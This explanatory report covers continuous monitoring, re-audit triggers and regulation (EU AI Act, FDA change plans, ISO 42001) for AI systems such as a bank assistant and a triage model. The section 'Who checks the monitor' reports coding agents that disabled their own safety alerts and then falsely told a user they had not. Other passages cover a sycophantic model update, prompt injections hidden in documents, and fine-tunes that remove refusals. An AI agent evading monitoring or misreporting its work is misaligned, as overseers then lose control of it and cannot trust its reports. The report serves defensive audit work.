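To know how many attacks its monitoring misses, the bank needs reliable information about what happened in each conversation, known as ground truth. Rao and colleagues found that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable. The bank may discover an improper refund weeks later when it checks its accounts, and it may never learn that the assistant revealed a customer's address. Customers' reports fill only some of the gaps. Participants in the NIST workshops expected most people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy.

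The bank can have staff read a random sample of conversations that raised no alert. If they read 3,000 and find no successful attack, the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed attacks is 0.1%, by the 3/*n* rule for attack tests. That could still mean up to 1,000 missed attacks in a million such conversations.

False alarms take up much of the analysts' time because attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a month and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations will raise about 1,090 alerts, of which 90, or 8%, are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 91 hours. Raising the alert threshold would save time but miss more attacks.

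Waiting for more data has a similar effect when changes are gradual. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as detecting when a system's behaviour changed, with a trade-off between false alarms and delay. E-values are one way to control false alarms. The cause may be a change in customers' questions, the model, the search component, the tools or the rules on refusals, so analysts need version records to identify it.

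The workload for human reviewers can be manageable if the monitor is good. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by internal coding agents in about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations, or about seven a day, triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level. These figures don't show how many problems the monitor missed.

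Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because the records contain whatever customers typed. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system that measures drift from structured descriptions of queries without using the raw text. The system runs in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The bank could similarly store only the topic, language and length of each message. That would be enough to calculate the stability index but not to investigate a prompt injection, which requires the exact wording. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a short period under strict access controls, and longer only for conversations under investigation.

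Having a second language model judge every conversation can be expensive. The bank can instead run simple rules on all traffic and use the judge for conversations that involve a tool, an uploaded file or an earlier alert. The judge should also review a random sample of the rest so that the bank can find out what the rules miss.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This happened without an attacker, and the bank could release a less secure model in the same way.

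OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before releasing the update. Results on its fixed test sets generally looked good. In an A/B test, it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

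The update added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured what the training had encouraged. If the bank trains its assistant on customer ratings, it needs other evidence to judge the result.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers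 had to keep the service stable.

Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days. At a million conversations a month, a bad update at the bank would affect about 160,000 conversations in that time. If the bank first sent only 1% of its traffic to the new version, the update would affect about 1,600, but a rare problem would take longer to notice.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. In some cases, it planned to let volunteers try a model before its release. It published these plans four days after the rollback began, too early to know whether they would work.

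### Who checks the monitor

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alerts, just like a working monitor when there is nothing to report. The team that runs the monitoring may not notice the failure, so the internal audit team should test the monitor independently.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both. On 3 October, an agent treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to disable alerts to the security team. The monitor kept recording its findings, but the alerts reached nobody (Zorz, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). In the case discovered on 6 October, an agent disconnected a program from the monitor so that the program would match a reference version,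 then falsely told the user that it had not done so. Neither run stopped automatically. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

OpenAI does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have a tendency to evade monitoring, and the company is developing tests to distinguish the two. The bank can act without knowing which is true, because in both cases the agents had enough access to change the monitoring. Neither the assistant nor any coding agent at the bank should be able to edit the alert rules, the list of people who receive alerts or the stored logs.

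OpenAI has updated the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents so that it blocks attempts to disable monitoring. Zorz reports that OpenAI also plans to require a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to shut down workloads that don't meet this requirement. Monitoring may become harder even where nobody disables it, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

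Auditors can test a monitor most directly by planting harmless imitation attacks in the live system and timing how long a person takes to respond. This tests the whole chain, including the delivery of alerts, which failed in OpenAI's first case. If the bank's staff respond to all of 60 planted attacks, the monitoring could still miss up to 5% of attacks of the same kinds, and the test provides little evidence about other kinds.

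Several routine checks can run between these tests. The monitor can send a test alert every hour, and the bank can treat a missing one as an alarm. The bank can hash the alert rules and the list of recipients along with the rest of the configuration. It can also compare the refunds in its accounts with the tool calls in the log, since a refund without a log entry means that part of the system is running unrecorded.

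A model update can accidentally disable a monitor. Some safety classifiers take a model's embeddings as input, and *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) notes that such systems are typically built on the assumption that embeddings stay much the same across versions. The auditor should therefore rerun the planted attacks after each update, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

The auditor should read the history of thresholds and closed alerts. If someone raised the alert threshold from 60 to 120 blocked attacks a day after a week of constant alarms, the old threshold may have been too low, or the staff may have been too busy to investigate. The bank should have recorded the reason for the change and who approved it.

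## What laws and standards require about repeat audits

Monitoring can show that a system has changed, but the law often determines whether the change requires a new audit. The rules differ mainly in what triggers one, which may be the passing of time, a change to the system, or an event observed while it runs, such as an accident or a new attack.

Several of these rules could apply to a hospital. Suppose a company sells emergency departments a model that suggests one of five urgency levels based on a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs, and fine-tunes it every quarter on recent cases. Some rules would allow these updates for years under a single approval, while others call for an outside assessment at least once a year.

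Few of the rules require an audit specifically of security. An EU conformity assessment covers cybersecurity along with accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and New York City's yearly audit measures only bias. The rules are still relevant here because each one determines when an earlier result is no longer valid.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before the sale. In this assessment, either the provider or an outside body, depending on the product, checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

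Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, applies this definition to a retailer's recruitment software. The software's assessment covered ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds video analysis. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. Other cases are less clear, such as retraining the software on the last 12 months of applications, lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, or replacing the underlying language model with a newer version.

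The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It can change while the weights stay the same. If the triage company starts to market its model for deciding who gets an intensive-care bed, the old assessment no longer covers the product. Someone else can also create a new purpose. In CERRE's example, a firm that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chat system becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The outcome is less clear when staff only use such a chat system to summarise CVs.

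The Act is also inconsistent about how certain the effect on compliance must be. In Article 3(23), the change must affect compliance. In the explanatory *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, is enough. The triage company might therefore need a new assessment for almost any unplanned fine-tune under the recital's wording, while under the article's it could first run a regression test to find out whether compliance has suffered. Recitals guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it, so the article's narrower reading is probably right, and the regression test would help to decide whether the law requires anything more.

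A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. The Act takes its concept of substantial modification from general EU product law, and CERRE points out that the Commission's guide to that law does not require new tests for aspects the change doesn't affect.

If the hospital's own staff make a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider of the modified system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies the help the hospital can then expect from the original company, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. However, CERRE finds no direct duty on the hospital to tell the company that it has modified the model.

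### Changes planned in advance

The company can avoid repeated assessments by having its quarterly fine-tunes assessed in advance. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, provided that the provider determined those changes beforehand and the initial assessment covered them. Recital 128 describes such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which does not obviously cover a fine-tune that engineers start by hand every three months. But the definition of substantial modification excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, so a well-documented plan should spare the company a new assessment even if the exemption for learning systems does not apply.

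A planned update to one product may still cause a problem in another. In a second example from CERRE, a hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The model's provider recalibrates it on data from newer patients under a declared plan, which is probably not a substantial modification. But a system that advises on anaesthetic doses and another that raises alarms on the ward both use the risk score, and neither system's provider has tested it with the new scores. The ward alarm could start to miss deteriorating patients even though nobody has changed it. Under the Act, each product is assessed separately, so the hospital is in the best position to notice such problems and should test the connected systems after each update.

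### Duties during operation, and the postponed dates

Three other articles apply between assessments. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifetime. Its cybersecurity paragraph lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs crafted to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still complies. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. An incident can force the triage company to investigate and correct the model, but it does not automatically trigger a new conformity assessment.

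As of December 2026, these high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The triage model belongs to both groups, since Annex III includes emergency patient triage and Annex I covers medical devices. For a system in both groups, the provider follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, but the recital that explains the dates does not specify which date applies, so the company should prepare for the earlier one.

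Medical-device law already applies to products of this kind. An outside body approved by the authorities audits the manufacturer's quality system at least once every 12 months, and changes that could affect safety or performance need its approval. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify these rules and alter the list in the AI Act's Annex I.

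The AI Act will limit certificates from outside bodies to five years for products under Annex I and four years for uses under Annex III.

Under the European Union's July regulation, products already on sale when the rules start to apply have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. A company that sold even one unit before then can keep selling the same model without a new assessment, as long as it does not change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

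Providers also lack much of the promised guidance. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a voluntary template for monitoring plans, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, which covers quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The cybersecurity standard is among those still in development.

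A high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on products with digital components, will count as meeting those in Article 15. The triage company can't rely on this, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

### When a fine-tune creates a new general-purpose model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model the triage company may have started from. Someone who modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the Act's top risk class and a third of 10²³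 for others.

The triage company's fine-tune is far below this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. A fine-tune on 50,000 cases of 1,000 tokens each takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is 100,000 times less than the threshold. Yet in experiments, fine-tunes of this size or smaller have removed most of a model's refusals. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should document a model, but it gives almost no indication of whether an earlier security test still holds.

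The providers of the largest models can sign a Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter has triggers of all three kinds. Signatories run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, for example by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. They must update a model's risk report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training or new tools that materially change what the model can do, new uses, serious incidents or near misses, and findings that undermine the earlier evaluations. If signatories change the model deliberately, they must finish updating the report before releasing the change. They also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

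The Code is one of the few sets of rules under which a new discovery can invalidate an old result even if the model has not changed. However, it is voluntary, and European Parliament Research notes that following it does not give the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

### Change plans at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of planned changes furthest. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI.

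1. The company describes the planned changes. It will fine-tune the model every quarter on recent adult cases from hospitals that use it. The inputs, the five levels of urgency and the intended use will stay the same.

2. It writes a protocol that covers how it collects data, how it retrains, how it tests the result and how it releases the update. The protocol might require the new model to recognise at least 95% of the most urgent patients in a separate test set, with no fall of more than two percentage points in any age group.

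3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. If it authorises the device, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.

5. Each quarter the company carries out the protocol. If the new model passes, the company records the results, informs users as the plan specifies and releases the model without a new application.

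6. If the model fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. A change that the plan doesn't cover, such as adding chest X-rays as an input, may need a new application.

The FDA's approval therefore depends heavily on the tests in step 2. Suppose the test set has 5,000 patients, of whom 200 belong in the most urgent group. If the model recognises 95% of those 200, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, and wider for each age group. The company's protocol forbids a fall of two points, but 200 patients are too few to detect one reliably. Testing the old and new models on the same patients can improve the comparison, but the company probably also needs a larger test set.

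A protocol that measures only accuracy would also miss security problems. An attacker could get poisoned cases into the quarterly data, or hide an instruction in a referral letter that a nurse pastes into the notes. US law separately requires makers of connected medical devices to have a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after sale. The company could combine that plan with the quarterly protocol by adding attack tests and data checks that have their own pass marks.

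### US banks, federal agencies and employers

In 2011, regulators told US banks to review each of their models at least once a year and to validate material changes. Their 2026 revision of that guidance, which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued as Bulletin 2026-13, excludes generative AI. It therefore covers a bank's lending scorecard but not its customer assistant, although an attacker has far more ways to manipulate the assistant. The bank must still manage its risks prudently under general banking law, but must decide for itself how often to audit the assistant.

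A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB M-25-21, requires federal agencies to conduct ongoing monitoring of high-impact AI, a category that would normally include triage in a veterans' hospital. The monitoring must check for harm to performance and security, and be designed to detect changes to the system, its data or the way people use it. Agencies also carry out periodic human reviews where feasible. The 2024 memorandum it replaced required such a review at least once a year and after significant modifications. The current rule therefore relies more on monitoring and less on scheduled reviews, so it works only if the agency monitors its systems well.

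Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use automated hiring software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. Compliance is easy to check, but changing the software doesn't trigger a new audit, so an employer could replace the model and still rely on the old result. Yearly results can go out of date well before they expire, as Facchini's repeated audit showed.

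### Certificates and the AI Controls Matrix

A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate lasts three years. An outside auditor returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year and does a full recertification audit at the end. Between visits, the company must reassess its risks at planned intervals or when something significant changes.

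The certificate covers the organisation's management system, not a particular model. An auditor would check that the triage company has a procedure for approving fine-tunes, and might examine the records of one or two. The company could keep its certificate through a dozen fine-tunes without the auditor attacking the model. A hospital should treat the certificate as evidence that someone is responsible for testing, and ask for the test results separately.

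The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a voluntary list of security controls, comes closer to a rule on repeat security audits. One control calls for an independent assessment at least annually, and another for assessments in response to "significant changes or emerging risks". The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) directs auditors to verify that such events trigger new or updated assessments, to request records of attack tests by independent specialists, and to check whether general security certificates covered AI-specific risks.

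The hospital has duties of its own under this scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) warn against relying solely on a provider's audits, which don't cover how the customer has configured and used the product. Auditors interview the hospital's staff about how they respond when a supplier updates or retrains a model, and check whether the hospital can revert to an earlier version.

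"Emerging risks" is a useful addition because it covers newly discovered attacks on a system that hasn't changed. But neither control sets a threshold for what is significant, so the company and its auditor have to agree on one.

### What developers require of themselves

Leading AI developers once used numerical triggers to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed in the relevant areas, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set the trigger at a doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's, from 2024, aimed for testing after a sixfold increase or three months of fine-tuning progress.

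All three companies later replaced these numbers. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, introduced risk reports every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models together, so the timing now depends more on the calendar than on the growth of any one model. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new frontier models, smaller updates that are unexpectedly capable, and deployment changes that mean an earlier report no longer reasonably applies. Google DeepMind's 2025 version calls for another risk assessment when a model gains meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

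The old triggers could miss a model that became more capable through new tools or better prompting, with hardly any extra training. The new ones can cover such cases but will be harder for outsiders to enforce, because "meaningful" and "unexpectedly" depend on the company's judgment, whereas anyone with the training records could check whether compute had quadrupled. None of these policies would require a test of the hospital's model after a routine fine-tune, because they cover the developer's own models and catastrophic risks.

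### One quarterly fine-tune under each rule

Suppose the triage company fine-tunes its model in April on ordinary cases. The inputs and intended purpose stay the same.

| Rule | What restarts the clock | Result for the April fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | No new assessment if the plan covers it; otherwise it depends on the effect |
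| EU rules on general-purpose models | A third of the original training compute | Nothing |
| FDA change plan | A failed test, or a change outside the plan | Release without a new application if it passes |
| OMB M-25-21, in a federal hospital | Problems or changes found by monitoring | Continued monitoring, with no fixed audit date |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | One year | Nothing before the next surveillance visit, apart from an internal risk assessment if the change is significant |
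| AI Controls Matrix | One year, a significant change or an emerging risk | A new independent assessment only if the change is significant |
| A yearly rule like New York City's | One year | Nothing until the old audit expires |

The rules treat this routine fine-tune in mostly the same way, but they differ more when something goes wrong. Suppose the new model is as accurate as before but follows hidden instructions in referral letters twice as often. Under an FDA plan that tests only accuracy, the company could release it. Under the EU Act, the loss of resilience could put the model in breach of Article 15, and a plan that never considered such a loss would be a poor defence. The yearly requirements would have no effect until they next fell due.

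Suppose instead that the company skips the April fine-tune, and in May a researcher publishes an attack that works on the existing model. Since nobody has modified anything, the EU Act would not require a new conformity assessment, but the company would have to deal with the flaw under its cybersecurity and monitoring duties. The AI Controls Matrix would call for a new independent assessment if the attack counts as an emerging risk. A surveillance auditor might not hear of the attack until the autumn.

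If the company instead extends the product to children, the weights and the hash may stay the same, but the change of purpose would probably require a new assessment in the EU and a new application to the FDA. An ISO certificate could continue unchanged if its scope already covers the product.

### Do vague triggers invite avoidance?

Most of these rules depend on words such as "substantial", "significant" or "material", and the company that would pay for a new audit usually decides first whether a change qualifies. It can describe a change as maintenance, or split a large change into several small ones. If each quarterly fine-tune may lower the recognition of urgent patients by up to two points from the previous version, four fine-tunes could lower it by eight points in a year without breaking the limit. The company can also describe its future changes so broadly that nearly everything counts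 as planned. CERRE acknowledges that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment.

Regulators can make the terms more precise. CERRE suggests listing which changes count and which do not, as EU guidance on medical software already does, with numerical limits where practical. It also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. The triage company could do this by comparing each new version with the last one that an outside body assessed. An auditor should also read the company's reasons for each decision that a change was not significant, since a long series of such decisions is worth investigating.

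Numerical thresholds can help if they measure the right thing. The compute threshold for general-purpose models is precise, but a small fine-tune that removed every refusal would fall below it. A limit on the attack success rate would be harder to agree on but more relevant to security.

### Do strict triggers discourage security fixes?

If every change required a new assessment, the triage company might leave a known flaw in place to avoid the cost and delay. If approval took three months, hospitals would have to use a vulnerable model or none in the meantime. The EU's exemption for older products creates a similar incentive, because a company keeps it only while the design stays essentially the same.

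Existing law partly addresses this objection. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a security update is not a substantial modification if it is designed to reduce risk and does not change the product's intended purpose. The FDA does not normally require a new application for a change that only strengthens a device's cybersecurity. According to CERRE, the test in the Commission's draft guidance on the Act is whether an update introduces new ways to attack the product, enables new attack scenarios, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. Under that test, the triage company could replace a vulnerable software package without delay.

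Such an exemption suits conventional software better than model weights. An engineer who corrects a faulty password check can usually predict what else will change. But if the triage company fine-tunes its model to ignore instructions in referral letters, the model may also start to ignore real warnings in them, such as "treat immediately". The company should therefore first look for a fix outside the model, such as stripping hidden text from letters. If it has to retrain, it could release the fix after a short regression test on attacks and urgent patients, and finish the full assessment afterwards.

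CERRE recommends that routine updates stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, CERRE members that could benefit from lighter rules, provided support or input for the paper's series, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. The paper's argument is sound for updates whose effects a company has measured. It is weaker for fine-tunes that nobody has tested for security, because the experiments on harmless training data show that a company cannot judge an update's effects on the model by how routine the process was.

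## Choosing which checks to repeat and how often

The law leaves many of these decisions to the organisation that runs the system. When the bank edits its assistant's system prompt or connects a new tool, it usually has to work out for itself which audit findings still hold. Repeating the whole audit after every change would be slow and expensive, so the bank needs a way to identify the findings a change could have affected.

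### Linking findings to the parts they depend on

The auditor can record, beside each finding, the parts of the system it depends on. Suppose the March audit produced four findings:

| Finding | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 12 of 1,000 attack messages succeeded | Weights, system prompt, filters, documents, tools |
| No refund above $50 goes through without an employee's approval | Payment software, list of approvers |
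| Every fine-tuning record has a known author | Version of the dataset |
| Only three employees can release a model | Access list of the model registry |

If the bank retrains on new chat logs in April, it has to recheck the attack result and who wrote the records. The findings on the refund limit and the release permissions still hold, because neither depends on the model. This gives the bank a practical reason to enforce its most important rules in ordinary software, where findings stay valid longer.

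Engineers use similar links in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) builds a safety case from a hazard analysis. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a given context, and each claim below it states that the system prevents one specific loss. When a change or an incident alters the hazard analysis, the links show which claims to revise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that evidence needs a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions.

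The links depend on an accurate description of the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme, or pursue hidden goals by deception. According to the review, a safety case should describe the model, the software around it, its tools and its environment, because otherwise nobody can tell what the argument covers. The review also recommends that the developer state the conditions under which the case stops being valid.

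Software can suggest links. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) lists methods that search for patterns, analyse the text of the argument or follow recorded connections to the system. One of these methods needs people to remove false matches. A missing link is worse than a false one because it leads the bank to skip a test it needed. To look for missing links, the auditor can retest a few findings that the change should not have affected. If one fails, the record is incomplete.

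The next table applies this approach to the assistant.

| Change | Main new risk | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | A deleted sentence was blocking some attacks | Fixed attacks, new attacks, leaks of the prompt |
| New document source | More people can plant instructions | Who can edit it, injections through its documents, who can retrieve them |
| New tool | A successful attack can do more damage | The tool's permissions and limits, all attacks with the tool connected |
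| Small fine-tune | Weaker refusals, poisoned records | The new records, a paired regression test, new attacks |
| Full retraining | Any learned behaviour may differ | All training data, lineage, backdoor scans, the full attack test |
| Compressed weights | Small changes in behaviour | The compression record, a paired regression test on the compressed file |
| New user group | Unfamiliar languages, habits and motives | Attacks and harmless questions typical of the group |
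| New use | More serious harm, different attackers | The threat model, the pass marks and an attack test designed for the use |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and similar systems, also matches the amount of testing to the change. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, while a change to a robot's core behaviour or physical authority may require re-evaluating the whole system. A refund tool gives the assistant a comparable kind of authority.

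The bank should test changes together, in the combination it will release. Adding a document source that outsiders can edit may be harmless while the assistant can only answer questions, and so may adding a payment tool while only employees can edit the documents. With both changes, an outsider could start a payment through a document.

### New uses of an unchanged assistant

A new use is easy to miss because the files, and so their hashes, may stay the same. Suppose a branch manager starts sending small firms to the assistant for loan advice, although the March audit covered only questions about card fees.

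A mistake can now do more harm, since bad advice on a loan could bankrupt a firm, while a wrong answer about a card fee may cost a customer a few dollars. Some answers that the auditor accepted in March would now count as failures. For example, "You will probably qualify" is harmless when a customer asks about a card, but a firm asking about a loan might sign a lease because of it.

Different uses may also attract different attackers. Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs an attacker $1. A success then costs about $1,000 on average. Nobody would spend that to get a $50 refund, but someone might to get a $30,000 loan. The same attack success rate could therefore deter attackers in one use and be far too high in another.

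With the new use, small firms also upload accounts, contracts and invoices, many of them written by other companies. A supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice, which an honest customer might then upload to the assistant. If the auditor assumed in March that attackers would need their own bank account, that assumption no longer holds.

Finally, people may rely on the answers more heavily. An employee who reads each answer before the customer does may catch mistakes, but that safeguard is gone if the bank later lets the assistant reject loan applications by itself. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want an audit to state the model's task, its expected users, its role in decisions and the uses it was not assessed for. The audit's conclusions apply only to the uses and conditions the auditor examined.

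The bank can compare this description with how people use the assistant. It can require staff to get approval before offering the assistant for a new purpose, and the auditor can check advertisements and staff training material for unapproved purposes. Customers may also find new uses without telling anyone. A monthly count of conversations about tasks outside the approved list would reveal these uses, provided that someone reads a sample of the conversations that the topic classifier couldn't place. The limit should be an absolute number rather than a percentage, since 300 loan conversations among a million others would be only about 0.03% of the total.

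After finding a new use, the auditor can keep the March findings on file hashes, data sources and software packages. They can also rescore the saved answers from March against stricter criteria, which takes little work and may reveal obvious problems within a day. But the March messages contain no attempts to get a loan by fraud, so the auditor still has to write and run new attacks. If the results are poor, the bank can block the new use and leave the approved one running.

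### Matching the timing to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose a mix of periodic, triggered and automated checks for the leading AI developers. Auditors would review matters that change slowly once or twice a year. Training runs would trigger reviews, as releases and incidents do, and automated monitoring would also track how people use the system. The schedule would also depend on how much a change could affect risk, and a lead auditor would combine the results.

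Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) draw similar conclusions from internal auditing practice in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly because attack techniques and models keep changing, that findings about logging and access controls last longer, and that findings about who makes decisions last longest. They cite an estimate of roughly 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, a yearly audit would examine about one release in three.

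Findings that change slowly can't replace those that change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not patched known vulnerabilities. If the bank reviewed only its approval procedures each year, it could miss a similar failure.

Brundage and colleagues want whole certificates, like single findings, to lapse when their conditions no longer hold. Each certificate would define what counts as a material change, and after such a change it would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that no longer meets the requirements must seek an amendment to its approval. For AI, there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to require recertification.

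If the bank edits its system prompt every week and a review takes two weeks, a certificate that lapsed as a whole after each edit would never be valid. Letting individual findings lapse would work better. After an edit, the certificate could show the attack results as "under review" and the refund limit as still valid. Companies would also have to tell auditors about planned changes, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so that the review could begin before the release.

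### Certificates that software keeps up to date

Continuous auditing based conformity assessment (CABCA) is a method for updating a certificate automatically. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (Knoblauch and Shrestha, 2025) tries it on a medical system that answers questions about images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices. The European standards body ETSI then published a full specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026).

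1. The company collects the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to its system.

2. It turns each requirement into something measurable, with a limit, a method and a frequency, and stores these in a file that software can read.

3. Software gathers the evidence and compares it with the limits. This happens on a schedule, whenever the company deploys a new model, and after events such as drift or a security anomaly.

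4. The software reports whether the system conforms. If a result is outside its limit, the system's status is revoked or adjusted.

5. The company corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

ETSI illustrates the method with an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and drafts replies. The assistant's answers and logs must not contain personal data in clear text. A scanner checks them every week and at each deployment, and the limit is 0.5% of entries. In the sample report, the scanner finds personal data in 0.3% of entries, so the assistant passes.

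The example makes a vague requirement testable, but much depends on the chosen limit. At a million answers a month, a 0.5% limit would allow 5,000 answers containing personal data. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. The sample report omits how many entries the scanner checked. If it found personal data in three of 1,000, the 95% interval would extend to about 0.9%, well above the limit. The specification requires companies to identify sources of uncertainty, so a real report should contain this information.

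A certification body could read the evidence through a secure connection and automatically renew or revoke a "living certificate". The specification also lets one company's assessment query a supplier's results. If the supplier agreed to take part, the bank's certificate could then change as soon as the supplier's model failed a check. The EU AI Act does not explicitly require any of this.

A living certificate, like any monitoring, covers only what someone chose to measure, so the scanner in ETSI's example would not detect that customers had started asking the assistant for legal advice.

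### Calculating the interval

The bank still has to decide how often to run its full audits. Suppose it audits every *T*, harmful changes happen at random times, and each audit finds a given change with probability *d*. The next audit is *T*/2 away on average. Each time an audit misses the change, the bank waits another *T*, and the average number of misses is (1 − *d*)/*d*. The mean time to discovery is therefore

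*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

With yearly audits that each find 80% of harmful changes, a harmful change goes undetected for an average of 6 + 12 × 0.25 = 9 months. With quarterly audits that each find only half, the average is 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 months. A cheaper, less thorough test can therefore be the better choice if the bank can run it more often.

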